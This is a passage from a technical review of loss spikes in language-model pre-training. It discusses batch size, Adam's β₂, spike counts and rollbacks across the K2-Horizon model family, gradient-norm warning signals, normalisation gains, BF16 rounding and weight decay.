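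| Different order of the data | still occurred |

The batch-size result appears to support the small-batch prediction, but the team doesn't say whether "earlier" means after fewer steps or after fewer tokens. If a run with 8,192 molecules per batch spiked at step 40,000 (after 328 million molecules) and a run with 2,048 spiked at step 80,000 (after 164 million), the smaller-batch run would have spiked after less data but more steps.

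The team also doesn't say how it set the learning rate when it changed the batch size. It scaled the learning rate with √B in a separate set of 138 runs used to plan the largest model. If it did the same in the spike experiments, the smaller batches spiked earlier despite their lower learning rates, which would be good evidence that noise caused the spikes. If it kept the learning rate fixed, the smaller batches may only have needed a lower one.

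The same project also had trouble with large batches. With Adam and AdamW, the loss stopped improving at batches above 16,000 molecules, or about 0.9 million tokens at 58 tokens per molecule. The team switched to LAMB, a variant of Adam that also scales each layer's step to the size of that layer's weights. The final run of the largest model used 4,096 molecules per batch, about 232,000 tokens, within the range of the DeepMind sweep.

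The depth result agrees with the earlier experiments on depth, though the team doesn't say whether it kept the width fixed while adding layers. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* reports seven spikes in a model with 8 layers and about 10 million parameters, trained at a fixed batch size of 2,048 sequences, so ten layers isn't a general threshold.

Two changes, neither involving batch size, fixed the problem. The team switched to a pre-norm architecture and lowered β₂. The final models used a β₂ of 0.997, so the second moment covered roughly the last 330 steps instead of the 1,000 covered by Adam's default. The team's ablation tests, which remove one change at a time, indicated that both changes mattered.

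### Small batches with a longer memory

Raising β₂ can also fix instability. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) noted that several earlier projects had seen spikes and severe instability with small batches. They suspected that those projects had shrunk the batch without changing β₂, so the second moment was averaged over too little text.

They measured Adam's memory by its half-life, the time after which a gradient's contribution to the second moment has halved. At a β₂ of 0.95, the half-life is 13.5 steps, because 0.95 to the power 13.5 is one half. The number of tokens in those steps depends on the batch size. To keep the half-life constant in tokens when the batch changes from B to B*, Marek and colleagues change β₂ as follows:

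new β₂ = (old β₂)^(B*/B)

Reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to one changes the value from 0.95 to 0.9999. The table shows the effect on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, with two other models for comparison.

| Run | Tokens per step | β₂ | Half-life (steps) | Half-life (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 512 sequences | 524,288 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 7 million |
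| GPT-2, 1 sequence, same β₂ | 1,024 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 14,000 |
| GPT-2, 1 sequence, adjusted β₂ | 1,024 | 0.9999 | 6,900 | 7 million |
| Largest MIST model | 232,000 | 0.997 | 231 | 54 million |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | 34 million | 0.95 | 13.5 | 450 million |

Most of the evidence for the rule comes from a 30-million-parameter model with query-key normalisation. Marek and colleagues trained it on 600 million tokens with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, and tuned the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ separately for each batch size. Training was stable even with a single sequence per batch, and all four optimisers they tried reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch size.

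They then applied the rule to another team's experiment, in which batches of 16 and 32 sequences had done worse than batches of 128 and 256 at a β₂ of 0.95. After they adjusted β₂, the small batches did as well as the large ones. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with one sequence per batch and an adjusted β₂ reached a lower loss than a standard AdamW set-up with 512 sequences per batch, although they hadn't tuned the AdamW settings for that model. Plain SGD, which doesn't use a second moment, matched the AdamW run with only one sequence per batch.

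When Marek and colleagues moved the learning rate, β₁ or β₂ away from its best value, the loss rose sharply with large batches but barely changed with one sequence per batch. This matches the direction of Meta's prediction, but the reason may be different. Every run read the same 600 million tokens, so a run with 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens per batch took only 286 steps, while a run with one sequence per batch took about 1.2 million. A run with so few steps has to make larger ones, and Marek and colleagues think this is why large-batch runs need more careful tuning. They measured final loss and didn't count spikes.

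MIST lowered β₂ as its remedy, while small language-model batches needed a higher value. These results are compatible if Adam's memory can be either too short or too long. The second moment has to cover enough tokens to average out noise, but few enough steps to adapt when gradients change size. At a β₂ of 0.95, it covers too few tokens when the batch is a single sequence. At 0.999, it may adapt too slowly in a large, deep model. This doesn't explain why a memory of 6,900 steps caused no trouble at a batch size of one, and Marek and colleagues leave open why their rule works.

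The rule also can't be applied directly to the largest runs. Starting from a β₂ of 0.95 at a batch size of 524,288 tokens, it would give about 0.04 at 34 million tokens, so Adam's second-moment estimate would depend almost entirely on the current gradient. The largest K2-Horizon model used 0.95 instead, so its second-moment estimate covered far more tokens than in any of the small-batch experiments, but very few steps.

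### Enlarging the batch in the middle of a run

Some teams enlarge the batch as training goes on, because φ grows and larger batches become more useful. *COPUS* describes a system that does this automatically and tests it on four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using AdamW with a β₂ of 0.95. Each run began with 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch. The system could at most double the batch in one step, and it scaled the learning rate with √B each time.

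Loss spikes were most visible at these changes and occurred less often between them. All were narrow, and the loss recovered within a few steps without intervention. According to the developers, the learning rate jumps at once while Adam's second moment still reflects the old gradients, so the steps are too long until the second moment catches up.

The arithmetic supports the first half of this explanation. Doubling the batch multiplies the learning rate by 1.41, which immediately lowers the stability threshold by 29%. A model whose curvature was near the old threshold is then above the new one.

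The second half is less clear. A larger batch makes gradients less noisy, so the old second moment is too large for the new gradients, which on its own would shorten the steps. The second moment is too small only for the new learning rate, and it grows only after the instability has enlarged the gradients. That growth would then end the spike.

After the spike, the second moment should settle at a lower level than before the change, because the gradients are less noisy. If noise dominates the second moment, the divisor ends up 1.41 times smaller and the preconditioned curvature 1.41 times higher. Together with the lower threshold, this halves the ratio of threshold to curvature. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the batch and raising the learning rate would then each account for half of that reduction. A run with the larger batch and an unchanged learning rate could test this, but the developers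 report none.

Enlarging the batch mid-run doesn't have to bring many spikes, since Llama 3 quadrupled its batch during training and had few.

The developers also trained three of the models with 1,024 sequences (2.1 million tokens) per batch from the beginning. These runs averaged losses of 6.9 to 8.0, compared with 2.9 to 3.3 for the runs with a growing batch. Most of the gap probably comes from taking too few steps, so it is weak evidence that batches of millions of tokens are unstable. The large-batch runs lasted only about 100 to 160 steps. Their learning rate was also eight times the base rate and peaked after only four steps, but another run with about 4 million tokens per batch and a tuned, much lower learning rate still had a loss of 6.2 after 47 minutes.

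### Batch size apart from the settings that change with it

None of these experiments changed only the batch size, and strictly speaking none could, because training with a larger batch requires either more text or fewer steps. When the batch size changes, β₂ can be held constant per step or per token, but not both. Keeping the learning rate the same may make training slower than it could be, while raising it lowers the threshold.

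Most of the evidence suggests that small batches are risky mainly when β₂ and the learning rate are set for larger ones. Chen and colleagues found that late divergence came sooner with smaller batches, and MIST also spiked earlier with them. But when Marek and colleagues adjusted β₂ and tuned the learning rate, training was stable at every batch size down to one sequence.

Large batches are risky partly because engineers raise the learning rate to make up for taking fewer steps. The work on curvature suggests that batch size itself also has an effect, though a smaller one, because less gradient noise shrinks the divisor in the optimizer's update, which raises the preconditioned curvature. Cohen and colleagues observed this in small models trained at constant learning rates.

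The evidence is thinnest at the batch sizes that large runs use. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted spikes while varying one model's batch size in the millions of tokens. Marek and colleagues reached 2.1 million tokens but measured only the loss. *K2-Horizon* applies the same spike detector to runs with 8.4 to 33.6 million tokens per batch, but the runs trained different models.

A fair comparison would take a lot of compute. A run of 10,000 steps at 32 million tokens per batch reads 320 billion tokens, 32 times as many as the longest run in the small-batch study, and the comparison would need several seeds at each batch size. Until someone does this, a planner who knows only a run's batch size can't tell whether increasing it would make the run more or less stable, because the effect depends on the learning rate and β₂ used with it.

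## Six models trained by one team in 2026: spikes counted the same way at every size

For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team trained six language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters and ran the same spike detector on every training log. The largest model had the most spikes per step, as Meta's size trend would suggest, but the smaller models did not follow that trend. The 7-billion-parameter model spiked four times as often as the 32-billion-parameter one, and a sparse model with 36 billion parameters spiked least often.

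### What the team varied

| Model | Layers | Width | Batch (million tokens) | Peak learning rate | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9B | 28 | 1,536 | 8.4 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 600,000 |
| 3.7B | 36 | 2,560 | 19.9 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100,000 |
| 7B | 36 | 4,096 | 19.9 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100,000 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 19.9 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100,000 |
| 36B-A4B | 48 | 2,560 | 19.9 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100,000 |
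| 375B-A23B | 61 | 6,144 | 33.6 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 450,000 |

The first four models are dense, and the last two are mixture-of-experts models. The number after the "A" in their names is the number of active parameters per token, in billions. All six used AdamW with a β₂ of 0.95, sequences of 8,192 tokens, and gradient clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever its norm exceeds 1.

The middle four models make the best comparison, because they trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same batch size, number of steps and weight decay. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models also trained on the same text as each other at every step, as did the 7B and 32B models.

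The learning rate is the main obstacle to comparing these models by size. In small sweeps, the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the active parameter count, and the team used that rule to set the production rates. Larger dense models in this family therefore always trained at lower rates. The 0.9B model's learning rate also decayed along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak, while the other five models held their peak rates until pre-training ended.

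The team trained the 375B model, its flagship, in two phases. After 210,000 steps, the team changed the mix of training text, discarded the optimiser's averages, raised the learning rate from near zero again over 1,000 steps, and trained for another 240,000 steps.

### A worked example of the detector

The detector's z-score is a step's distance above the recent median loss, divided by the run's usual fluctuation. The flagship's one-step spike from 0.89 to 1.07 scored about 15, so the usual fluctuation at that point was about 0.18 / 15, or 0.012. A step needed a loss of about 0.95 to pass the threshold of 5. Here is how the rule would treat a made-up stretch of seven steps with that median and fluctuation:

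| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| z | 0 | 6.7 | 15 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0 |

An episode starts at step 2, ends once steps 5, 6 and 7 have all stayed below 2, and counts once. A jump in the loss to 0.96 at step 6 would have been part of the same episode.

The OLMo project counts spikes differently. Its spike score, which *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) also uses, is the percentage of steps whose gradient norm is more than seven standard deviations from its mean over the last 1,000 steps. Outliers distort means and standard deviations more than medians. One value 100 standard deviations from the mean would make the standard deviation of a 1,000-step window 3.3 times larger, so for the next 1,000 steps a spike would have to be 23 of the original standard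 deviations above the mean to count. The K2 rule avoids this problem, but its counts can't be compared with OLMo-style scores.

When a run resumes from an earlier checkpoint, the steps it had already taken past that checkpoint are discarded and don't contribute to the final model. The K2 Team calls the remaining history the accepted trajectory. It counts spikes separately on the accepted trajectory and in the discarded steps, but scores both against the median and fluctuation of the accepted trajectory.

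### Spikes and rollbacks in each run

| Run | Accepted episodes | Erased episodes | Rollbacks | Accepted episodes per 100,000 steps | Accepted episodes per trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 | 37 | 18 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 36B-A4B | 30 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 40 | 12 |
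| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 30 | 9 |

A rollback here means a return of more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints. The team usually responded to a spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint, which doesn't count as a rollback.

Spike rates don't rise or fall steadily with total parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, they are 11, 20, 37, 9, 3 and then 40 and 30 per 100,000 steps. Depth is no better as a predictor, since the deepest model (the 32B, with 64 layers) has the second-lowest rate. Active parameters don't work either, since the flagship has only 23.6 billion, fewer than the 32B model.

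The ranking also depends on whether episodes are counted per step or per token. The flagship has the most per step, but it took fewer steps than the others, with more tokens in each, so the 7B model has the most per token. The per-token rate is more useful for training on a fixed amount of text, and the per-step rate for studying the optimiser.

Most of these spikes did little visible harm. The four models trained on the same text have nearly identical loss curves once each curve is divided by its final value, although the 7B model had 13 times as many accepted episodes as the 36B-A4B. The rollbacks did more harm. The 7B model's deepest rollback discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens of training.

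### Three pairs of models

The 3.7B and 7B models have the same depth, batch size and number of steps, but the 7B model is 1.6 times as wide. It had 1.8 times as many accepted episodes, and 43 rollbacks compared with one, even though its learning rate was 25% lower. Width is the most likely cause.

The earlier experiments found depth more dangerous than width, but the ones that used noisy data lowered the learning rate in proportion to width, and the K2 Team didn't. That rule would have cut the rate from 4 × 10⁻⁴ at a width of 2,560 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ at the 7B model's width of 4,096, but the 7B model trained at 3 × 10⁻⁴. The 32B model trained at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, below the rule's 2 × 10⁻⁴. Among the three dense models that shared a batch size, the spike rate rises with the learning rate relative to the rule's. Three runs are too few to establish that, and the flagship doesn't fit the pattern, because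 its learning rate was also below the rule's.

A sparse model trained elsewhere gives some support for width as a predictor of instability. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a preliminary run with a sharp loss spike that smaller models didn't have. The spike came back when the developers removed layers but kept the original width and number of active experts, so it didn't require the model's full depth. It came with rapidly growing outputs from the expert blocks, and a penalty on the size of those outputs kept a later run stable.

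The 32B model was trained on the same batches as the 7B, but had 64 layers instead of 36 and 4.6 times as many parameters. It had a quarter as many accepted episodes and 13 rollbacks instead of 43.

This is the clearest evidence in the family that neither size nor depth alone is enough to predict instability. It doesn't show that depth is harmless, because the team also halved the learning rate, which doubles Adam's stability threshold from about 127,000 to 253,000. The added layers may well have raised the curvature by a smaller factor. A 32B run at the 7B model's learning rate would settle the question, but it would take as much compute as the original.

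Because the two models trained on identical batches, comparing them could also show how much the text itself contributes to spikes. If particular batches set off spikes, the models should often have spiked at the same steps. Anyone can check this in the training logs, which the K2 Team has released for both models.

The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models have the same width, learning rate and batches. The 36B-A4B model has 12 more layers and about ten times as many total parameters, yet it had 30 accepted episodes, compared with 225 for the 3.7B model. It was rolled back five times and the 3.7B model once, so which model looks less stable depends on the count used, though both rollback counts are small.

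The sparse model differs in three other ways. It sends each token through a few of its feed-forward experts, routes the value vectors in attention (the content that one token passes to another) through a few experts too, and has an attention gate, a learned multiplier on each entry of the attention output. Sparsity alone probably doesn't explain its stability, since the flagship is also sparse and had the most trouble. The gate is a more plausible explanation. In the 450-million-parameter models of *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, adding a gate to one attention design cut the share of steps with extreme gradients from 0.046% to 0.011%. However, that gate used a different activation function, and the measure counts gradient jumps, not loss spikes.

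Each model in these pairs is a single run. The differences are too large to be counting noise if episodes are independent, but episodes aren't always independent, because one bad stretch can produce many. In the noisy-data experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed could also end differently.

### The flagship

Phase 1 of the flagship had 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, and phase 2 had 4.6. The 7B model had 3.9, and the other four had 1.2 or fewer. The flagship also had the largest batch, so it is the only run in the family that fits Meta's prediction about batch size.

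Several things weaken that reading, starting with repeated counting. Near step 200,520, late in phase 1, the team resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before rolling back to an earlier one got training past the problem. The detector counts each replay separately, so if every attempt spiked, this one problem accounts for over a fifth of the 184 erased episodes.

The rate of rollbacks fell by a factor of three between the two phases, even though depth, width, batch size and peak learning rate were identical. The data had changed, with more web text and with code-reasoning data replacing some of the source code. The optimiser had restarted with fresh averages, and the model had already trained on 7 trillion tokens. Any of these could be responsible. A forecast based only on size, depth and batch size would have been the same for both phases.

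The flagship also lacked a safeguard that the four middle models had. Ordinary normalisation divides a vector of d entries by its typical size, after which a single entry can be as large as √d. In the four middle models, the K2 Team split the vector into groups and normalised each group separately, which lowers the limit to the square root of the group's length.

| Model | Width | Groups | Largest possible entry |
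| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9B | 1,536 | 1 | 39 |
| 3.7B | 2,560 | 2 | 36 |
| 7B | 4,096 | 4 | 32 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 4 | 36 |
| 36B-A4B | 2,560 | 2 | 36 |
| 375B-A23B | 6,144 | 1 | 78 |

The team credits this with much better stability but gives no side-by-side counts. It can't explain the order among the middle four models, where the 7B model has the lowest limit and the most spikes. It could explain part of the flagship's instability, which a reader of the raw counts would attribute to model size or batch size.

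### Production batch sizes

The K2 Team first planned a batch of 67 million tokens for the flagship, close to DeepSeek-V3's 63 million. It tested this target on 61-layer models with widths of 512, 640 and 768 and batches of 1.4 to 2.1 million tokens. For each model, it compared the scaled-down target with a batch about half that size, using the best of nine learning rates for each. The smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On held-out text, it lowered the loss by 1.1% and 0.4% at two widths and raised it by 0.1% at the third. The team halved the flagship's target because of these loss results. There is no flagship run at 67 million tokens, so the larger batch's effect on stability is unknown.

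A batch of 34 million tokens per update is modest by 2026 standards. According to the published settings collected in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026), GPT-3 finished at 3.2 million in 2020, and Kimi K2 used 67 million throughout its run in 2025. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reached 75.5 and 94.4 million. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports a run that reached about 100 million and never needed a rollback. That run did have loss spikes, most of which its developers traced to low-precision arithmetic and unusually large activations.

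*LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an older run by the group that built K2-Horizon. It is a useful comparison because the model has the same dimensions as Meta's 65B model, with 65 billion parameters and 80 layers of width 8,192. The run used 2,040 sequences per batch, where Meta used 8,192, and a learning rate about 2.5 times higher than Meta's. The team saw many harmless spikes and two serious ones in roughly 335,000 steps.

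| Run | Batch (million tokens) | Reported stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 540B | 1 → 2.1 → 4.2 | about 20 spikes |
| LLM360 K2 65B | 4.2 | many harmless spikes, two serious ones |
| Llama 3 405B | 4 → 8 → 16 | few spikes, none needing intervention |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 33.6 | 154 accepted episodes, 40 rollbacks |
| InfiX-V1 | up to about 100 | spikes, but no rollbacks |

Surprisingly, PaLM, the run that started the discussion of spikes in very large models, never used more than 4.2 million tokens per step, half the batch of the smallest K2-Horizon model. Across teams, batch size in tokens predicts stability no better than parameter count does. The comparison is loose, because teams differed in what they counted as a spike and when they intervened.

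### A larger batch makes the same jump score higher

The K2 detector applies one definition of a spike to every run, but it measures each jump in units of the run's own noise, which depends on batch size. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) explains that random noise in gradients shrinks with the square root of the batch size, and the same should hold for the loss. The same jump in loss should therefore measure as a larger spike in a run with a larger batch.

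The flagship's batch was 1.68 times that of the middle four models, which would make its fluctuation about 1.3 times smaller. If the fluctuation is 0.012 in the flagship and 0.0156 in one of the middle four, a jump of 0.07 scores 5.8 in the flagship, which counts as a spike, and 4.5 in the smaller model, which doesn't. The flagship's batch is also four times that of the 0.9B model, so the same jump would score twice as high in the flagship as in the 0.9B model.

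This probably doesn't inflate the flagship's count much. Its median phase 1 episode peaked at a z of about 17, which would still be 13 after dividing by 1.3. Only episodes that peaked between 5 and 6.5 would drop out. The correction also assumes that all the noise comes from sampling the text. Models of different sizes may fluctuate by different amounts on the same batch, and the detector hides that difference too.

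Batch size doesn't distort comparisons among the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models, since they all used the same one. Rollbacks depend on what the engineers decided to tolerate, not on z-scores. Of the flagship's 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike episode.

### Constant learning rates and late spikes

*K2-V2* describes a dense model with 80 layers of width 8,192 and a batch of 9.8 million tokens. The vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. In K2-Horizon, that share was much lower, between 43% and 67% for the runs at a constant learning rate, counting erased episodes as the earlier report did. If spikes were spread evenly over a run, 40% of them would come in that period, so the 3.7B and 7B models, at 46% and 43%, were nearly as likely to spike late as early.

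The K2 Team attributes this pattern to the learning rate. The learning rate decayed along a cosine curve for both K2-V2 and the 0.9B model, the only K2-Horizon run with most of its spikes near the start (91% in the first 40% of the run). During that first 40%, the 0.9B model had about 25 spike episodes per 100,000 steps, compared with 24 for the 3.7B model. Afterward, the 0.9B model had about 2 per 100,000 steps, while the 3.7B model still had 18. The smallest model's low overall figure is therefore due in large part to its learning-rate schedule, and is weak evidence of how stable a small model is at its peak learning rate.

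The learning rate decayed slowly at first. At the 40% mark, the 0.9B model's learning rate was still 69% of its peak, and it averaged about a third of the peak over the rest of the run. That is enough to triple the stability threshold on average.

However, the two schedules were used for different models, and no two models in the family differ only in schedule. K2-V2 is closest in design to the 32B model and had the same peak learning rate. But it was deeper and wider, used half the batch size, and trained on mostly natural text, whereas about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data were synthetic.

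After pre-training the flagship, the K2 Team trained it for another 57,000 steps on longer texts, with the batch unchanged and the learning rate falling to a tenth of its peak. Only 12 spike episodes appeared on the accepted trajectory, and ten of them scored between 5.0 and 5.8, just above the threshold. But the team rolled training back three times, or 5.3 times per 100,000 steps, which is no better than in phase 2. The team calls this stage more stable, and the spikes support that, but three rollbacks are too few to show whether serious failures became rarer.

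### Gradient norms as a warning

Spikes would do less harm if the training program had enough warning to save a checkpoint or lower the learning rate first. The K2 Team tested whether the most convenient signal, the norm of the whole model's gradient, could provide that warning. The team modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step from the gradient norm over the preceding steps, controlling for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes.

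The gradient norm clearly predicted a spike only in the last ten steps before it. For each standard deviation that the log gradient norm was higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times higher in phase 1 and 1.8 times higher in phase 2. Rises 11 to 100 steps before the spike did not measurably improve the prediction. The team suspects that the late rise is already part of the spike.

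Even if the signal were real, it would make a poor alarm. Phase 1 had 83 accepted episodes in 210,000 steps, or about one in 2,500. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would multiply the odds by 3.6, to about one spike in 700 such steps.

Gradient norms better explain which spikes do harm. Liu and colleagues noticed that spikes usually come with large gradients, which clipping scales down, so a brief spike barely changes the model. Spikes lasting more than 100 steps also include steps with small gradients, which are not clipped while the loss is still high. On the K2-Horizon flagship, clipping acted on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2.

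Spikes can be predicted much further ahead in small models. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tests many warning signals on a small transformer that learns to add numbers modulo a fixed integer. A rule based on the minimum gradient norm warned of 22 of 23 spikes, one based on the minimum loss caught all 23, and one based on the largest update norm caught only 15. A model trained on one simple task has a far cleaner loss curve than one trained on trillions of tokens of mixed text, and *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* attributes the difficulty of exact prediction to noise from random batches.

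The K2-Horizon result doesn't count against Meta's theory, because the theory is about gradients shrinking in a few layers, and a norm taken over the whole model depends mostly on the layers with the largest gradients. If the total were near 0.1, a drop in one layer's norm from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ wouldn't visibly change it. In the small transformer of *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, the second moment of the embedding and of the value matrices shrank by a factor of about 0.999 per step before each of seven spikes. That factor is β₂, the rate at which Adam's second moment decays when new gradients are close to zero. Logging the second moment layer by layer would show whether this decay also happens in a model of the flagship's size.

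## Small models that spike: optimiser memory, rounding, normalisation and weight decay

Several teams have made instability appear or disappear in small models by changing other factors while keeping size, depth and batch size fixed.

### Adam's memory

Adam divides its updates by the square root of its second-moment estimate, v, which lags when gradients shrink or grow suddenly. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* attributes spikes to this lag.

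The parabola ½x² shows how it works. The gradient is x, so without momentum each step multiplies x by 1 − η/√v. Take a learning rate η of 0.01:

1. While √v is 0.1, each step removes 10% of the distance to the minimum, and x soon becomes far smaller than √v.
2. The tiny gradients now add almost nothing to v, which decays by a factor of β₂ per step. Each step therefore moves x by a growing fraction of its distance from the minimum.
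3. When √v reaches 0.005, the multiplier is −1. This is the stability threshold, where x changes sign at each step without shrinking.
4. When √v reaches 0.004, the multiplier is −1.5, so x grows by half at each step. If x had shrunk to 10⁻⁶, it would need about 20 steps to catch up with √v. Meanwhile v keeps falling, so x grows faster and faster.
5. Once x is larger than √v, v starts to rise. The steps become shorter, the loss falls again, and the cycle can restart.

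β₂ determines how quickly v can end the spike. To double v in a single step, a gradient must be about 32 times as large as √v when β₂ is 0.999, but only 3.3 times when it is 0.9.

In one of the team's runs on this parabola, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the preconditioned curvature crossed the threshold at step 782. The second moment kept falling until step 845, which by my arithmetic would have raised the curvature to about 37% above the threshold. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, the second moment followed the gradient closely, and the loss only oscillated. Both settings differed between these runs, but the team also varied β₂ alone in a two-layer network without momentum. Larger β₂ values gave bigger spikes, and smaller ones gave frequent small oscillations.

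A falling learning rate raises the threshold but may not prevent it from being crossed. The team proved that on the parabola, a learning rate that decays as a power of the step number still leads to instability if β₂ is close enough to 1.

This sequence can occur with only one parameter and no layers or batches. Unlike the mechanism in Meta's theory, it doesn't require gradients near ε. With a learning rate of 0.001 and β₁ of 0.9, the crossing on the parabola occurs when √v is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 2,600 times the usual ε.

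The team then looked for the same sequence in transformers. The 8-layer model with about 10 million parameters spiked seven times at a β₂ of 0.999 and became more stable when they retrained it at 0.9. The steepest curvature alone predicted spikes poorly, because an instability in one direction takes time to dominate the gradient. Curvature along the gradient was a better predictor, staying above the threshold for three steps in a row at all seven spikes and at no other time.

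The larger test used the 16-layer, 187-million-parameter model. Over runs of 100 billion tokens, its spikes became less frequent each time the team lowered β₂, from 0.999 to 0.9 and then to 0.85. In the one spike the team examined closely, curvature along the gradient again rose above the threshold. Tracking curvature takes a lot of computation in models much larger than this, so nobody has checked the full sequence in a model with billions of parameters.

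A lower β₂ doesn't remove all spikes. All six K2-Horizon models used 0.95 and still had 977 accepted spike episodes in total. Spikes with the same mechanism can also differ in how much harm they do. In a small transformer trained on 1,800 sequences, the test loss improved after some spikes and never recovered after others, although the curvature crossed the same threshold each time.

### Normalisation gains and a loss of 610 nats

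Chen and colleagues studied brief spikes and slow divergence separately and found a different cause for each. They produced brief spikes in 162-million-parameter models by using peak learning rates of 0.1 to 0.3, more than 100 times the rate used for any K2-Horizon model.

At the height of one spike, the team looked for the model's worst prediction on held-out text. It occurred in the word "Commandery", which was split into two tokens. After "Command", the model should have predicted "ery", but it gave an enormous score to "ible". The loss on that token was 610 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁵. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would have given a loss of 10.8 nats. When they replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7 nats.

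A few such tokens can cause a visible spike. If 0.2% of the tokens in a batch each have a loss of 300, they add 0.6 to the average. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model then learned less well. Skipping the batch that set off a spike and restoring an earlier optimiser state only postponed the next one. As in the K2-Horizon replays, the problem was in the state of the model or the optimiser, not just in the text.

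The models' normalisation layers mattered most. In many language models, these layers also multiply each normalised entry by a learned number called a gain, but the spiking models had no gains. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models. The two models in each pair differed only in whether they had gains. All five models without gains spiked, and all five with gains trained smoothly.

A forecast based only on size, depth and batch size must be the same for both models in a pair, so it would be right for exactly five of these ten runs. Many modern models already have gains, so a lack of gains probably doesn't explain most spikes in recent large runs.

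### Rounding and slow divergence

Models with gains could still fail, but slowly and after long training. Chen and colleagues traced these failures to the output layer, which computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Adam makes the average logit drift. The output layer's gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average output weights unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by a different number, so the results no longer cancel. For example, gradients of +1 and −1 with divisors of 2 and 0.5 become +0.5 and −2.

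This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But large runs usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that becomes coarser as numbers grow. Neighbouring BF16 values are 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 rounds both to −1,024, so the probabilities become 50% each.

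The team trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and varied the precision of the output layer to test whether rounding causes the failures. The table shows how many of five seeds failed at each peak learning rate. A run failed if the loss on held-out text was at least 0.01 above its best value for three evaluations in a row in the second half of training.

| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
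| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | not run | not run | not run | not run | 0 of 5 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 32-bit stored weights | not run | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 16-bit throughout | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Within a column, only the precision changes. At a learning rate of 0.1, precision determined whether every seed failed or none did. All three remedies tested in the 16-bit format prevented the failures and kept the rounding error small: the z-loss, re-centring the output weights after each step, and training the output layer with SGD.

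These results don't show that rounding also causes brief spikes, and other evidence is mixed. The InfiX-V1 developers partly blamed low precision for their spikes, but higher precision didn't help MIST.

### Weight decay on normalised weights

If a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix, weight decay can halve the weights without changing the model's predictions, because normalisation restores the output to its usual size. But an optimiser step of a given size changes the direction of smaller weights more. A step of 0.1 at right angles to a weight vector turns it by about 6 degrees if the vector has length 1, and by 45 degrees if it has length 0.1.

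Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, work out the effect exactly. If multiplying the weights u by a positive number α leaves the loss L unchanged, then L(αu) = L(u). Differentiating once and then twice gives

gradient at αu = (1/α) × gradient at u

curvature at αu = (1/α²) × curvature at u

Halving the weights therefore doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. Under plain gradient descent, training becomes unstable once the weight vector is shorter than

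critical length = √(ηρ/2), where ρ = length² × steepest curvature

Shrinking the weights doesn't change ρ. Suppose a layer has weights of length 10 and a steepest curvature of 5, so ρ, the curvature times the squared length, is 500. At a learning rate of 0.003, the critical length is about 0.87, and weight decay would have to shrink the weights more than tenfold to reach it. At a learning rate of 0.03, the critical length is about 2.7.

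The effect should be weaker under Adam, whose divisor eventually grows with the gradients, so halving the weights only doubles the preconditioned curvature.

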